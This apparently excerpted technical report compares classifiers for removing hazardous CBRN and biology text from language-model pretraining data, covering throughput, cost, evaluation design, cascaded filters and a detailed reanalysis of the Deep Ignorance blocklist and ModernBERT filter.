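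**Padding** can cut an encoder's speed by half or more. Warner and colleagues also timed the encoders on texts averaging 256 tokens, and BERT-base fell from 180,400 tokens per second to 90,200, exactly what padding every text to 512 tokens would produce. They ran GTE-en-MLM-base both with and without a library that removes padding, which gives a cleaner comparison. The library made almost no difference on texts of equal length, but on texts of varied length it doubled the speed for short documents (from 61,800 to 128,600 tokens per second) and nearly tripled it for long ones (from 23,400 to 67,300).

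Sorting documents by length before batching recovers much of this loss without a special library. NVIDIA's *fineweb edu* page, which documents a version of the FineWeb-Edu classifier, lists sorting by length as the default.

**Numerical precision** is the number of bits the GPU uses for each number. Moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers halves the memory traffic and usually speeds up an encoder considerably, with little effect on its scores. NVIDIA's example code uses 16-bit numbers. The developer should still compare the 16-bit and 32-bit scores on a few thousand documents, because a small shift matters when the threshold is far out in the tail of the scores.

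**Tokenization** normally runs on the CPU. Warner and colleagues used synthetic documents with set token counts, so their speeds probably exclude tokenization time. If the CPU can't prepare 148,000 tokens per second for each GPU running ModernBERT-base, the GPU will sit idle part of the time. The developer can tokenize in advance, and NVIDIA's classifier has an option to reuse existing tokens, which helps when several students share a tokenizer. The student usually can't use tokens prepared for training the large model, because its tokenizer splits text differently. For the same reason, the student's token count for the corpus may be several per cent higher or lower than the published count.

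**Disk read speed** matters mostly for the fastest students. At about four bytes per token, the corpus takes up roughly 40 terabytes. A GPU running ModernBERT-large needs only about 0.2 megabytes of text per second, so 512 of them need about 107 megabytes per second. Finishing a fastText pass in one day requires about 460 megabytes per second from storage, and the machines also have to decompress the files. Storage, rather than the classifier, may therefore limit the speed of a fastText pass.

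### Comparing CPU work with GPU work

In the table of measured speeds, fastText takes 12,000 thread-hours and ModernBERT-base takes 20,800 GPU-hours on long texts, which makes fastText look less than twice as cheap. But an hour of one CPU thread costs far less than an hour of a GPU. To compare them, the developer has to convert both into money:

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour + thread-hours × price per thread-hour

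Suppose a thread costs $0.04 an hour and an RTX 4090 costs $0.40. These prices are only illustrative.

| Student | Hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fastText | 12,000 thread-hours | $480 |
| ModernBERT-base | 20,800 GPU-hours | $8,320 |
| ModernBERT-large | 55,800 GPU-hours | $22,320 |

At these prices fastText is about 17 times cheaper than ModernBERT-base and 46 times cheaper than ModernBERT-large. It can be cheaper still for a developer who already rents GPU servers, whose CPU cores are often idle. Luxical's speed on a laptop processor needs the same conversion. The 460-fold gap between character n-grams and DistilBERT in Beskorovainyi's test of product names doesn't help estimate a budget, because both ran on a CPU and few developers would run a transformer over 10 billion documents that way.

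An H100 or MI300X costs several times as much per hour as an RTX 4090, so FineWeb-Edu's 6,000 GPU-hours and ModernBERT-base's 20,800 are closer in cost than in hours.

### Estimating cost from parameter counts

When nobody has timed a model, the developer can fall back on the earlier formula, 2 × parameters × tokens. For 10 trillion tokens:

- ModernBERT-large: 2 × 395 million × 10 trillion = 7.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs
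- A teacher with 70 billion parameters: 2 × 70 billion × 10 trillion = 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

By this count the teacher needs about 177 times as much compute as ModernBERT-large, which raises the total from 55,800 GPU-hours to nearly 10 million on an RTX 4090. Essential AI measured 0.62 documents per second for Qwen2.5-72B on an MI300X, or about 4.5 million hours for 10 billion documents. The cards differ, and Qwen also had to process instructions and write a long answer, but either figure is too high for most developers to run the teacher over the full corpus.

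The count is much less reliable for choosing between students. Multiplying each encoder's measured speed by twice its parameters gives the rate of useful arithmetic that the formula implies. On the same RTX 4090 with 512-token texts, the rate is about 44 trillion FLOPs per second for ModernBERT-base, 41 trillion for ModernBERT-large and 21 trillion for DeBERTaV3-large. For GTE-en-MLM-large on 8,192-token texts, it is 14 trillion. Assuming the same rate for every encoder could make the cost estimate wrong by a factor of three.

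The error comes partly from leaving out the attention weights, which have no parameters of their own and become more numerous as texts get longer. The formula also counts the token embedding table, which needs almost no arithmetic but holds 50,368 × 768 numbers in ModernBERT-base, about 26% of all the parameters. It also ignores the time the GPU spends moving data and waiting for the next batch.

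Parameter count is also a poor guide to speed when the classifier generates text. Essential AI's student has 64 times fewer parameters than its teacher, but it was only 3.6 times as fast when both models used the same instructions and wrote the same long answers. When both wrote short answers without instructions, it was 11 times as fast. A small model that writes one token at a time doesn't do enough arithmetic to keep the GPU busy.

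The developer can avoid these errors by timing each student on 10,000 documents from the corpus. This takes ModernBERT-large a little over three minutes at about 50,000 tokens per second. If the timing includes reading and tokenizing, the developer can scale it directly to the full pass.

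## Testing the candidates on the corpus itself

After timing the students, the developer knows which ones fit its compute budget. To choose among them, it needs to know how many of the hazardous documents in its corpus each would catch and how much harmless text each would discard. It can rarely learn this from published scores, because every paper uses its own test documents, definition of the hazard and threshold.

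A fair test uses random documents from the corpus and gives every student the same training examples and test labels. The test labels should come from experts, or at least from a stronger labeller than the teacher. If the teacher also labels the test set, a student that copies the teacher's mistakes gets credit for them. The developer has to keep copies of training documents out of the test set, since web corpora contain many duplicates.

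*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on building an Arabic language model, describes a test like this for fastText quality filters. The developers had people label a sample of web pages, leaving out one source because a classifier had been trained on it. On one subset of the pages, one classifier did poorly and another moderately well, so a developer should check the results for each part of the corpus as well as the average.

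### Anthropic's test on synthetic documents

The study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic is the clearest published case of a test set that pointed to the wrong classifier. They wanted to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and they compared these methods:

| Method | How it scores a document | Model behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted classifier, two versions | A language model checks the document against a written policy on CBRN content | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
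| Fine-tuned classifier | A language model learns from labelled harmful and harmless examples | A model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Holdout loss, two versions | Compares how well an ordinary model and a CBRN specialist predict the document | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| fastText | Adds up evidence from words and bigrams | None |
| Name matching | Measures how densely the document mentions entries on a list of harmful CBRN names | None |

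Holdout loss works because a model that has seen a lot of CBRN text predicts other CBRN text unusually well. Chen and colleagues made this specialist model either by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents or by putting such documents in its prompt.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated some. For the harmless class, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test. For the harmful class, a version of the same model that complies with harmful requests answered WMDP questions. On this test set the prompted classifier came first with an F1 of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned classifier came second with 0.94. The study's text does not give fastText's score, but the ranking implies that it was no higher than 0.94. Chen and colleagues did not score name matching because it targets only some of the hazards.

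They scanned the corpus with the small classifier, which takes less compute to run, and tried two additions to it: the list of names, which flagged documents in parallel, and the prompted classifier as a second step. They then pretrained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, drawing the filtered data from a larger pool so that both sets had the same number of examples.

The list of names brought no consistent improvement. The prompted classifier made the filter worse. Models trained on data from the two-step filter scored slightly higher on the CBRN questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues therefore chose the small fine-tuned classifier alone. At a threshold of 0.939, it lowered accuracy on the CBRN questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing gets 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

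(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Each accuracy has a margin of ±0.4 points. If that margin is a standard error, the 33% has a standard error of five or six points. Chemistry, biology, general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant drop. The mathematics results were noisier, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing, so the study can't show how much the same filter would remove from a model that would otherwise know the subject well.

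Chen and colleagues suggest that the second step failed because real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, and because the boundary of "harmful" may be too subtle to describe in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples.

The first explanation is more worrying for anyone choosing a student by F1. Every document in the test set was an AI-written answer to an exam question, so the test had no scanned papers, forum threads or news reports about outbreaks. Its harmless class was ordinary chemistry and biology, which is easier to separate from weapons material than a vaccine paper is. A classifier could score 0.96 on such documents without being able to make the distinctions that matter in a corpus. Even for synthetic text, a lead of 0.02 between two classifiers near the top of the scale is weak evidence that one is better.

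F1 also didn't show how the second step would fail. If the prompted classifier reviewed the documents the small one had flagged, as "two-step" suggests, it could only clear documents, and every hazardous document it cleared by mistake went back into the training data. Chen and colleagues read samples of flagged documents and found that the samples matched the content they wanted to remove. Reading flagged documents checks precision, but it can't find the hazardous documents that a filter lets through.

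Reviewing flagged documents can still reveal that a classifier flags too much. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) scored about 500 million documents with SafeLM, a ready-made safety classifier that grades text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and treated every document graded 3 or higher as harmful. Those documents held 5.5% of the tokens. They could be mostly harmful text or mostly false alarms, and the simplest way to find out is to read a random sample. At two minutes per document, one expert can read 1,000 documents in about 33 hours, a small effort compared with a full pass over the corpus.

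### How many documents the test needs

Recall is a proportion, so the usual formula gives the number of hazardous documents needed to measure it with 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) / d²

Here r is the expected recall and d is the margin of error. For a recall of 95% and a margin of 2 points, n = 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456. The last column of the table shows how many random documents would contain n hazardous ones if one document in 1,000 is hazardous.

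| Margin of error at 95% recall | Hazardous documents | Random documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ±5 points | 73 | 73,000 |
| ±3 points | 203 | 203,000 |
| ±2 points | 456 | 456,000 |
| ±1 point | 1,825 | 1,825,000 |

A teacher can read all 456,000 documents, which is too many for a group of experts. At the 1.4 documents per second that Essential AI measured for its 32-billion-parameter teacher, this takes about 90 GPU-hours. If the teacher wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents, experts then have to check about 5,000 documents. Experts never see the hazardous documents that the teacher misses, so this method overstates every student's recall.

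To save labelling effort, the developer can score a million random documents with all the students, group them by the highest score from any student, and label a sample from each group, sampling more heavily where hazards are likely. Each labelled document then counts for as many documents as it represents, so the weighted sample reflects the true prevalence of hazards. The numbers below are invented.

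| Highest score from any student | Documents | Labelled | Each counts for | Hazardous found | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 180 | 900 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 1,500 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Low | 900,000 | 1,500 | 600 | 0 | 0 |

If the bottom group held no hazardous documents, a filter that removed the whole top group would have a recall of 900/960, or 94%. But finding none among 1,500 documents from the bottom group is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/1,500, or 0.2%. At that rate, the bottom group would hold 1,800 hazardous documents and the filter's recall would be 33%. To be confident that the bottom group holds no more than 20 hazardous documents, the developer would have to label about 135,000 documents from it.

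Hazardous documents that no student flags lower every student's recall by the same proportion, so leaving them out doesn't change the ranking. But a developer who tells a regulator that its filter catches 95% of hazards needs the 135,000 labels to support that claim.

### Comparing students at equal recall

Suppose one student has 90% recall and a 0.2% false-positive rate at its default threshold, and another has 96% and 0.6%. These figures don't show which is better, because lowering the first student's threshold to reach 96% recall might raise its false-positive rate above 0.6%. The developer should therefore choose a target recall, set each student's threshold to reach it on one set of labelled documents, and compare false-positive rates on another set. If the developer uses the same set for both steps, the thresholds will fit its quirks and the results will look too good.

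Measuring false positives takes many documents but little expert time. To measure a rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, the developer needs about 96,000 harmless documents. Almost all randomly sampled documents are harmless, so experts only have to read the ones each student flags, which will be about a hundred plus any true hazards. The developer can then use the false-positive rate in the prevalence formula from the first section to calculate the precision to expect in the corpus.

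A random sample contains few documents from the subjects most at risk of being wrongly flagged, though. If 2% of the corpus concerns biology or medicine, 96,000 documents include about 1,900 from those fields. A student that wrongly flags 3% of them would produce about 58 false alarms, which is only 0.06% of the whole sample, so the overall rate would obscure the problem. The developer should draw a separate sample of several thousand documents from biology and medicine and report the false-alarm rate on it too.

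Testing all the students on the same documents also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose student A catches 433 of 456 hazardous documents and student B catches 419. On separate sets of 456, the 3-point gap would be 1.87 standard errors, just short of the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. On the same set, the developer can ignore the documents that both students catch or both miss. If A alone catches 25 and B alone catches 11, the gap is 14 / √36, or 2.33 standard errors.

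### Testing rare terms, context and length

An average over random documents can hide a specific weakness, so the developer should also build small tests around the cases where the three families of student differ most.

To test rare terms, the developer picks perhaps 50 strain names, genes or methods and removes every training document that mentions them. The developer then tests each student on hazardous documents that contain those terms. The drop in recall, compared with hazardous documents that use familiar terms, measures how much the student relies on having seen a term before. A fastText model should lose the most recall and an encoder the least, but the size of the gap will depend on the hazard. The test also needs harmless documents that mention the same terms, such as a news story about a strain, because otherwise a student that flagged every unfamiliar string would score well.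 With 73 documents in each group, each recall estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points at 95% recall and more at lower recall.

The test of context uses pairs of texts that share most of their words but deserve different labels, such as a laboratory protocol and a news report about the same experiment. The developer counts how often the student gives the hazardous text the higher score, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. With 100 pairs and a result of 75%, the margin of error is about 8 points. Chen and colleagues' experience suggests that synthetic documents make the task too easy, so real pairs from the corpus are better than pairs written by a language model.

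The third test measures how well a student finds one hazardous passage in a long document. The developer scores harmless documents of several lengths, inserts a passage of about 200 words near the beginning, middle or end, and scores them again. A student that truncates its input will miss every passage beyond its window, and the score of one that averages will rise less in longer documents. The harmless text should come from the kinds of page that surround hazardous passages in the corpus, because Khan and T's classifier worked well only when the filler resembled its training text.

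Passages of this kind may be common. Rathi and Radford counted the medical tokens in their corpus of educational web pages. About 23% of documents had none, 40% had some but were at most a tenth medical, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Specialist weapons knowledge is probably less scattered than medicine, but the developer can check by having the teacher label a sample of documents in chunks.

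### Evidence from quality filters

Developers have compared students for hazard filtering far less often than for quality filtering, which selects the text that makes a model most capable. The quality-filtering comparisons have given conflicting results on whether fastText is good enough.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found in *DataComp-LM* that fastText beat several filters that need more compute. They applied each filter to the same web data, trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on what remained, and averaged the model's accuracy over 22 tasks, scaled so that 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

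| Filter | Score |
| --- | --- |
| fastText | 30.2 |
| Average confidence of a small language model in the words | 29.2 |
| Perplexity (keep text that a small language model predicts easily) | 29.0 |
| AskLLM (ask a language model whether the document is useful) | 28.6 |
| No model-based filter | 27.5 |
| Linear classifier on frozen BGE embeddings | 27.2 |

Many developers took this as a reason to use fastText, but the comparison did not include a fine-tuned encoder, and it predates ModernBERT. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not sufficiently explore variation between training runs, so gaps of a point or less may be noise.

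The choice of training examples mattered at least as much as the type of filter. With 6.9-billion-parameter models, a fastText filter whose positive examples were instructions with answers and Reddit explanations scored 41.0, while filters with more conventional positives, such as Wikipedia, scored between 34.7 and 37.5. A developer who compares students trained on different examples will therefore mostly be measuring the effect of the examples.

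Marin, an open project for building language models, directly compared fastText with an encoder. *Fasttext vs BERT* trained a fastText bigram model and fully fine-tuned a BERT model on the same task, with MMLU questions as positive examples and pages from the DataComp-LM pool as negatives. The researchers scored FineWeb pages with each classifier and trained 1.4-billion-parameter language models on the top 10% or 20%. The language model trained on BERT's top 20% did best. On Paloma, a collection of many kinds of text, training on BERT's selections beat training on fastText's by about 0.015 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At four bytes per token, that means the language model trained on BERT's selections gave each correct next token about 4% more probability on average.

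Marin's researchers concluded that there was no real reason to use fastText, since they had enough compute to run BERT models over a corpus the size of Common Crawl. They acknowledged that other positive examples might change the result, and they think a larger starting pool would probably have favoured the stricter 10% cut. The write-up describes one run per setting, so the gap needs confirming with repeat runs. But both students were trained on the same examples, so the comparison is better evidence on the choice of student than a ranking of different filtering methods.

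The results of even a well-run comparison of quality filters apply only partly to hazard filters. When a quality filter keeps the best tenth of the web, mistakes near its threshold hardly matter, because one good page can replace another with little loss. A hazard filter removes perhaps 1% of the corpus and has to find nearly all of a rare class, so its success depends on how well it classifies the hardest documents.

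Quality also has no agreed definition outside the benchmarks that measure it. Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality were of limited value for choosing training data. A quality filter can therefore succeed for reasons unrelated to any judgment of the text. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on French and English models, describes hiding 35 benchmark documents in a web corpus and ranking everything with four quality classifiers. The DataComp-LM fastText classifier ranked some of them so high that keeping only the top 5% of pages would make those documents about 20 times as likely to appear in training, so leaked test questions could account for some of the gains from such filters. However, when Li and colleagues removed the overlap with two benchmarks from their data and retrained, scores did not fall.

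In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), a fastText quality filter made the opposite error. It assigned a probability of zero to many well-written, informative texts, apparently because it had learned to treat news articles and other text outside the question-and-answer format as low quality. This kind of shortcut learning makes a quality filter discard some good text, but it could make a hazard filter miss most hazards in an unfamiliar format.

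Scale also affects quality filtering and hazard filtering differently. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that quality filtering seems to stop mattering as training compute grows, though it remains useful when compute is scarce. Its experiments covered only ordinary dense transformers without later training stages. In contrast, Rathi and Radford found that filtering out a subject set larger models back further. A large developer might reasonably use a quality filter that takes little compute and still spend more compute on an accurate hazard filter.

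### From a better classifier to a better-filtered model

A classifier's score measures how well it agrees with the labels, but the developer wants to know what the trained model will be unable to do. Rathi and Radford have the best evidence on how classifier accuracy affects the trained model. They took the six classifiers from their series of increasingly accurate medical probes, set each threshold so that exactly 20% of tokens scored above it, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on each filtered corpus. Because every filter removed the same amount of text, differences between the models came from which tokens were removed. Better classifiers generally produced models that were worse at predicting medical text at a given level of ability on other text.

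This supports using classifier accuracy to choose a student, at least when the test documents resemble the corpus. But the evidence covers one subject and one family of students, and all six classifiers learned from the same labels. Two students with nearly equal F1 can also disagree about which documents to remove, so the developer should read a sample of the disagreements. The experiment judged the trained models by how well they predicted text, which may not match what they can do. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's report on a large language model, found that how well models predicted held-out text from the training distribution was a poor guide to their benchmark rankings.

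Rathi and Radford also directly measured how labeling errors affect filtering. They randomly flipped some of their best classifier's labels, filtered the corpus with the altered labels, and trained models on the result. The best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. Flipping 5% of its labels raises that to about 15%, and flipping 10% raises it to about 19%. The first few points of extra error weakened the filter most, and further errors had progressively less effect. Replacing a good classifier with a very good one may therefore improve the filter more than the small gain in F1 suggests.

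Random flips imitate real mistakes only crudely, because they leak a small sample of every medical topic. A real student classifier is more likely to miss one topic entirely, such as a technique absent from its training examples, and the model pretrained on the filtered corpus could then learn that topic in full. *DETER* (2026), which describes both filtering medical text and training models to perform badly on it, lists missed subdomains and false positives among the classifier errors whose effects remain unresolved.

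Rathi and Radford argue that a developer with a weak student can compensate by lowering the threshold, if the model being pretrained is large enough. An aggressive filter removes nearly all of the hazardous text and much, but not all, of the harmless text on related subjects, and a large model can still learn those subjects from what remains. In their experiment, removing more tokens brought the larger models closer to the goal of being poor at medicine and good at other subjects. It also made the models worse at everything, including the text they were meant to predict well.

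Rathi and Radford varied the threshold of their best classifier, which ranked tokens well at every setting. Their experiment supports lowering the threshold of a good student and accepting some loss of harmless text. It is weaker support for doing the same with a poor student, which ranks tokens badly. If a student can't tell vaccine research from hazardous virology, it will reach 95% recall only by removing most vaccine research, and a larger language model can't relearn a subject that has almost vanished from its corpus. Better labels or a stronger classifier are safer fixes for a poor student.

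Coarse labels made Rathi and Radford's token classifiers only slightly less accurate and only slightly worse as filters, though the gap in filtering grew with the size of the language model.

The developer can run a small version of this test before a full pass. In the DataComp-LM setup, training a 412-million-parameter model takes about 26 hours on one H100, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model takes 240, compared with 3,700 for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Across ten ways of selecting data, Li and colleagues found that scores from the two smaller sizes correlated with those from the largest at 0.84 and 0.96, respectively. A developer with two or three finalists can therefore use the smaller models to rank them by their effect on a trained model.

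That method needs some changes for hazards. A small model knows too little to answer questions about a specialist subject, so a low score would not show that the filter worked. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models were too weak for medical exams, so they measured how well those models predicted medical text instead. They also trained on educational pages, because even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical and biology tests after training on ordinary web text. A developer testing for a rare hazard would probably have to add proxy documents to the training mixture, or the unfiltered model would learn too little about the hazard for filtering to make a measurable difference.

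The filter also has to be in place from the start of the test run. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering became about ten times less effective, so a developer can't save money by applying each student only to the last part of an existing run.

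## Putting a cheap filter before a stronger one

A full pass of ModernBERT-large over 10 trillion tokens takes about 55,600 GPU-hours, most of them spent on documents clearly unrelated to hazardous biology, such as recipes, match reports and product pages. A cascade avoids much of this work by first running a filter that needs almost no compute. The filter keeps irrelevant documents in the corpus and passes the rest to a stronger classifier, which decides what to remove.

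### The arithmetic of two stages

total recall = first stage's recall × second stage's recall on the hazardous documents it receives

cost = cost of the first pass + escalation rate × cost of a full pass of the second stage

Suppose the first stage catches 97% of hazardous documents and passes on 5% of the corpus's tokens, and the second catches 95% of the hazardous documents it receives. The second stage then takes about 2,800 GPU-hours instead of 55,600, and total recall is 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92%. If the corpus has 10 billion documents and one in 1,000 is hazardous, the two stages together leave about 285,000 more hazardous documents in the training data than the second stage would alone.

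Multiplying the two stages' recall figures works only if the second was measured on documents that passed the first stage. If a developer instead measured the encoder's recall as 95% on all hazardous documents, total recall depends on how much the two stages' misses overlap. It is 95% if the encoder also misses every document the first stage misses, and 92% if the two never miss the same document. Running the whole cascade on labelled documents and counting the hazardous ones that pass both stages avoids the problem.

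A cascade removes only documents that both stages flag, so it can't produce more false alarms than the second stage alone, but it may not produce many fewer. Suppose the second-stage encoder would wrongly flag 10,000 of a million harmless documents. Most of these concern biology or medicine, which the first stage also tends to escalate. If 9,500 of them are among 50,000 harmless documents that the first stage escalates, the encoder's false-positive rate on those documents is 19%, and the first stage prevents only 500 false alarms. The developer should therefore train and test the second stage on escalated documents, which are much harder to classify than random ones.

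Lowering the first stage's threshold uses more GPU-hours because the second stage has to score more text, while lowering the second stage's threshold removes more harmless text. If sending 10% of tokens to the second stage instead of 5% raised the first stage's recall from 97% to 99%, total recall would rise from 92% to 94% and the filter would use another 2,800 GPU-hours.

Developers of ordinary training data use the same method. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) runs a quick language check before extracting each page's text, to find the roughly 5% of Common Crawl that is in Japanese. The check has a recall of 0.967 and a precision of 0.888, so only about 5.4% of pages go on to the slower steps. Losing 3.3% of Japanese pages hardly matters when billions remain, but misses matter more in a hazard filter.

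Yandex's developers used a cascade to find factual documents. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes how they trained classifiers with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same labels. The two had similar F1 scores but ranked documents quite differently. Adding documents that the larger one scored above 0.8 gave the most consistent benchmark gains, so the smaller one had been rejecting useful text. Running the larger classifier over everything would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. The cascade runs the smaller one first and keeps about 95% of the relevant documents for less than a tenth of that compute, so it can't be sending more than a tenth of the text to the larger one. A similar F1 evidently doesn't qualify a small classifier as a first stage, and the developer has to check its recall at the low threshold it will use.

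### The blocklist in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues published the most detailed account of a cascade for a biological hazard. Their first stage is a blocklist, a list of terms to search for in every document. To build it, they had Llama 3.3 70B process 15,231 WMDP papers containing proxy knowledge and extract scientific keywords unlikely to appear in general text. The model then checked that each keyword was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers kept only terms with at least 40% of their occurrences in proxy papers, a cut-off they chose using validation data. This left 6,178 terms. A document containing two or more of them goes to the second stage.

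O'Brien and colleagues tested the blocklist on two sets of documents:

| Test documents | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From WMDP, including rewritten versions | 98.0% | 58.3% |
| The same, plus web pages labelled by Llama | 98.2% | 44.0% |

The low precision is expected, because many of the terms are also used in ordinary virology, immunology and laboratory practice. The published counts imply that the blocklist flagged about 53% of the harmless documents in the first set, which are mostly general biology papers.

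The second row adds less than it seems to. Llama labelled only web pages that the blocklist had already escalated, so the blocklist was bound to flag all of them, harmless or not. This alone explains the fall in precision and the tiny rise in recall.

The 98% is a weak guide to recall on web pages for the same reason. The blocklist's terms came from WMDP papers, and the test documents were other WMDP papers and language-model rewrites of them as lectures, exams and articles. The rewrites probably keep much of the original vocabulary. The blocklist cleared 91.58% of the documents in the pretraining corpus because they contained fewer than two blocked terms, and the test includes no hazardous web pages of that kind.

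The paper's other numbers allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Llama judged 8,538 of the 74,865 escalated web pages, or 11.4%, to contain proxy knowledge. If those pages were a fair sample of the 8.42% of documents that the blocklist escalated, about 0.96% of the corpus is escalated proxy material. The blocklist's true recall then depends on how much proxy material it cleared:

| Share of cleared documents with proxy knowledge | Blocklist's recall on the corpus |
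| --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.3% | 78% |

Having the teacher label 30,000 random cleared documents would show which row is closest to the truth. If it found no proxy knowledge in them, the true share of cleared documents containing it would very probably be below 0.01%. The labelling would take less than half the compute that O'Brien and colleagues spent labelling escalated pages.

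### The ModernBERT stage

For the second stage, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned all of ModernBERT-large for one epoch. The 198,184 training documents came from three sources:

| Source | Proxy | Not proxy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers and other texts labelled by experts | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| The same material rewritten by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Escalated web pages labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |

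The web pages come from the blocklist's output, so the classifier trains on the kind of harmless page it will have to clear. The researchers also tried BERT and SciBERT. They found that ModernBERT did better and suggest that its longer window was the reason, but they don't give the scores. They tuned the settings only lightly, to avoid overfitting.

The classifier scores long documents in chunks and flags a document if any chunk passes the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues used two thresholds, 0.0105 and 0.5:

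| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Blocklist, then ModernBERT at 0.0105 | not given | 4.96% |
| Blocklist, then ModernBERT at 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

Annealing is a final phase of training on richer data, in this case 50 billion tokens, half from web pages and the rest from scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions with answers. A threshold of 0.0105 removes any document that the classifier gives at least about a 1% chance of containing proxy knowledge. Even at this low threshold, ModernBERT cleared nearly half of the annealing documents that the blocklist had escalated. At a threshold of 0.5, it cleared 78% of them and 89% of the escalated pretraining documents.

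ModernBERT flagged 11.2% of the escalated pretraining documents at the higher threshold, close to the 11.4% that Llama, its teacher, classified as proxy material. ModernBERT seems to reproduce Llama's overall rate, though the two models could still classify individual documents differently.

The paper's table of classification results covers only the blocklist. The later version that O'Brien and colleagues published at ICLR 2026 also lacks precision and recall for ModernBERT alone, so the published results are not enough to calculate the filter's total recall. If the second stage had 95% recall on the documents it receives, total recall would fall from the blocklist's 98% to 93%. With 80% recall, it would fall to 78%. The only evidence of how much ModernBERT wrongly cleared comes from the trained models.

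### One stage compared with two

The researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on each version of the data. The proxy score below averages two tests drawn from WMDP's biology questions. The first has 868 multiple-choice questions that are hard to answer by guessing. In the second, the model rates each possible answer to 1,076 questions without seeing the alternatives. Random guessing gives 25% on both. The general score averages four standard tests: MMLU (academic subjects), PIQA (physical common sense), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation). The scores for the 0.5 threshold come from the model page for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, and the others come from the paper.

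| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Proxy knowledge | General knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| Blocklist | Two stages | 30.38% | 57.88% |
| Two stages | Blocklist | 30.97% | 56.22% |
| Two stages | Two stages | 30.50% | 57.37% |
| Two stages at 0.5 | Two stages at 0.5 | 33.70% | 55.83% |

The unfiltered model scores 14.66 points above chance on proxy knowledge. Filtering with the blocklist alone removes 67% of that advantage. Adding the second stage lowers this figure only slightly, to 62%, at its low threshold, but to 41% at a threshold of 0.5.

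The result at 0.5 has two plausible explanations. ModernBERT may give low scores to many documents that contain proxy knowledge, or the language model may work out some answers from ordinary virology that the classifier was right to clear. Better labels would fix the first problem, but only a broader definition of the hazard would fix the second. Expert labels on a few hundred documents scoring between 0.0105 and 0.5 would help to distinguish the two explanations.

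The advantage of two stages over one is less clear than it looks in the table. Two stages beat the blocklist alone by 1.84 points on general knowledge, but 1.13 of those points come from LAMBADA, which doesn't test biology. LAMBADA scores also changed a lot for reasons unrelated to filtering. The unfiltered model's score fell from 63.03% to 47.08% during annealing. On MMLU, the only one of the four tests that includes academic biology, the blocklist model scored 43.21%, the two-stage model 43.91% and the unfiltered model 44.92%.

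EleutherAI also released the models from before annealing, and their order is reversed on both measures. The model with two-stage filtering scored 29.12% on proxy knowledge and 58.98% on general knowledge, compared with 29.47% and 60.02% for the blocklist alone. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a score near 35% on 868 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so differences of half a point between filters are probably noise.

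For the model that used the blocklist in pretraining and both filter stages in annealing, O'Brien and colleagues also replaced removed documents with ones that the blocklist had escalated and ModernBERT had cleared. They did this to keep a similar amount of science in the mixture, so the model's general score reflects the replacements as well as the filter.

A blocklist alone did about as well as the cascade by these measures, even though it discarded more than 8% of the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues found this surprising and concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. They still expect better filters to achieve more while removing far less data.

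Their conclusion is reasonable for general ability, but the tests could easily miss harm to the subjects where the blocklist removes the most text. Their separate biology score covers only high-school and college biology, leaving out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with WMDP. A hospital or vaccine laboratory choosing a model would care about those subjects. The main reason to add a second stage is to keep text that the blocklist alone would remove, and nobody has yet measured how much that text would help a model trained for such users.

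### What the filter cost

O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering used 0.83% of the FLOPs used in training. The main text attributes this share to ModernBERT, but the appendix shows that it covers the whole pipeline:

| Job | FLOPs | Share of filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B, writing synthetic documents | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, labelling web pages | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
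| Training ModernBERT | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Running ModernBERT on escalated pretraining documents | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 27% |
| Running ModernBERT on escalated annealing documents | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |
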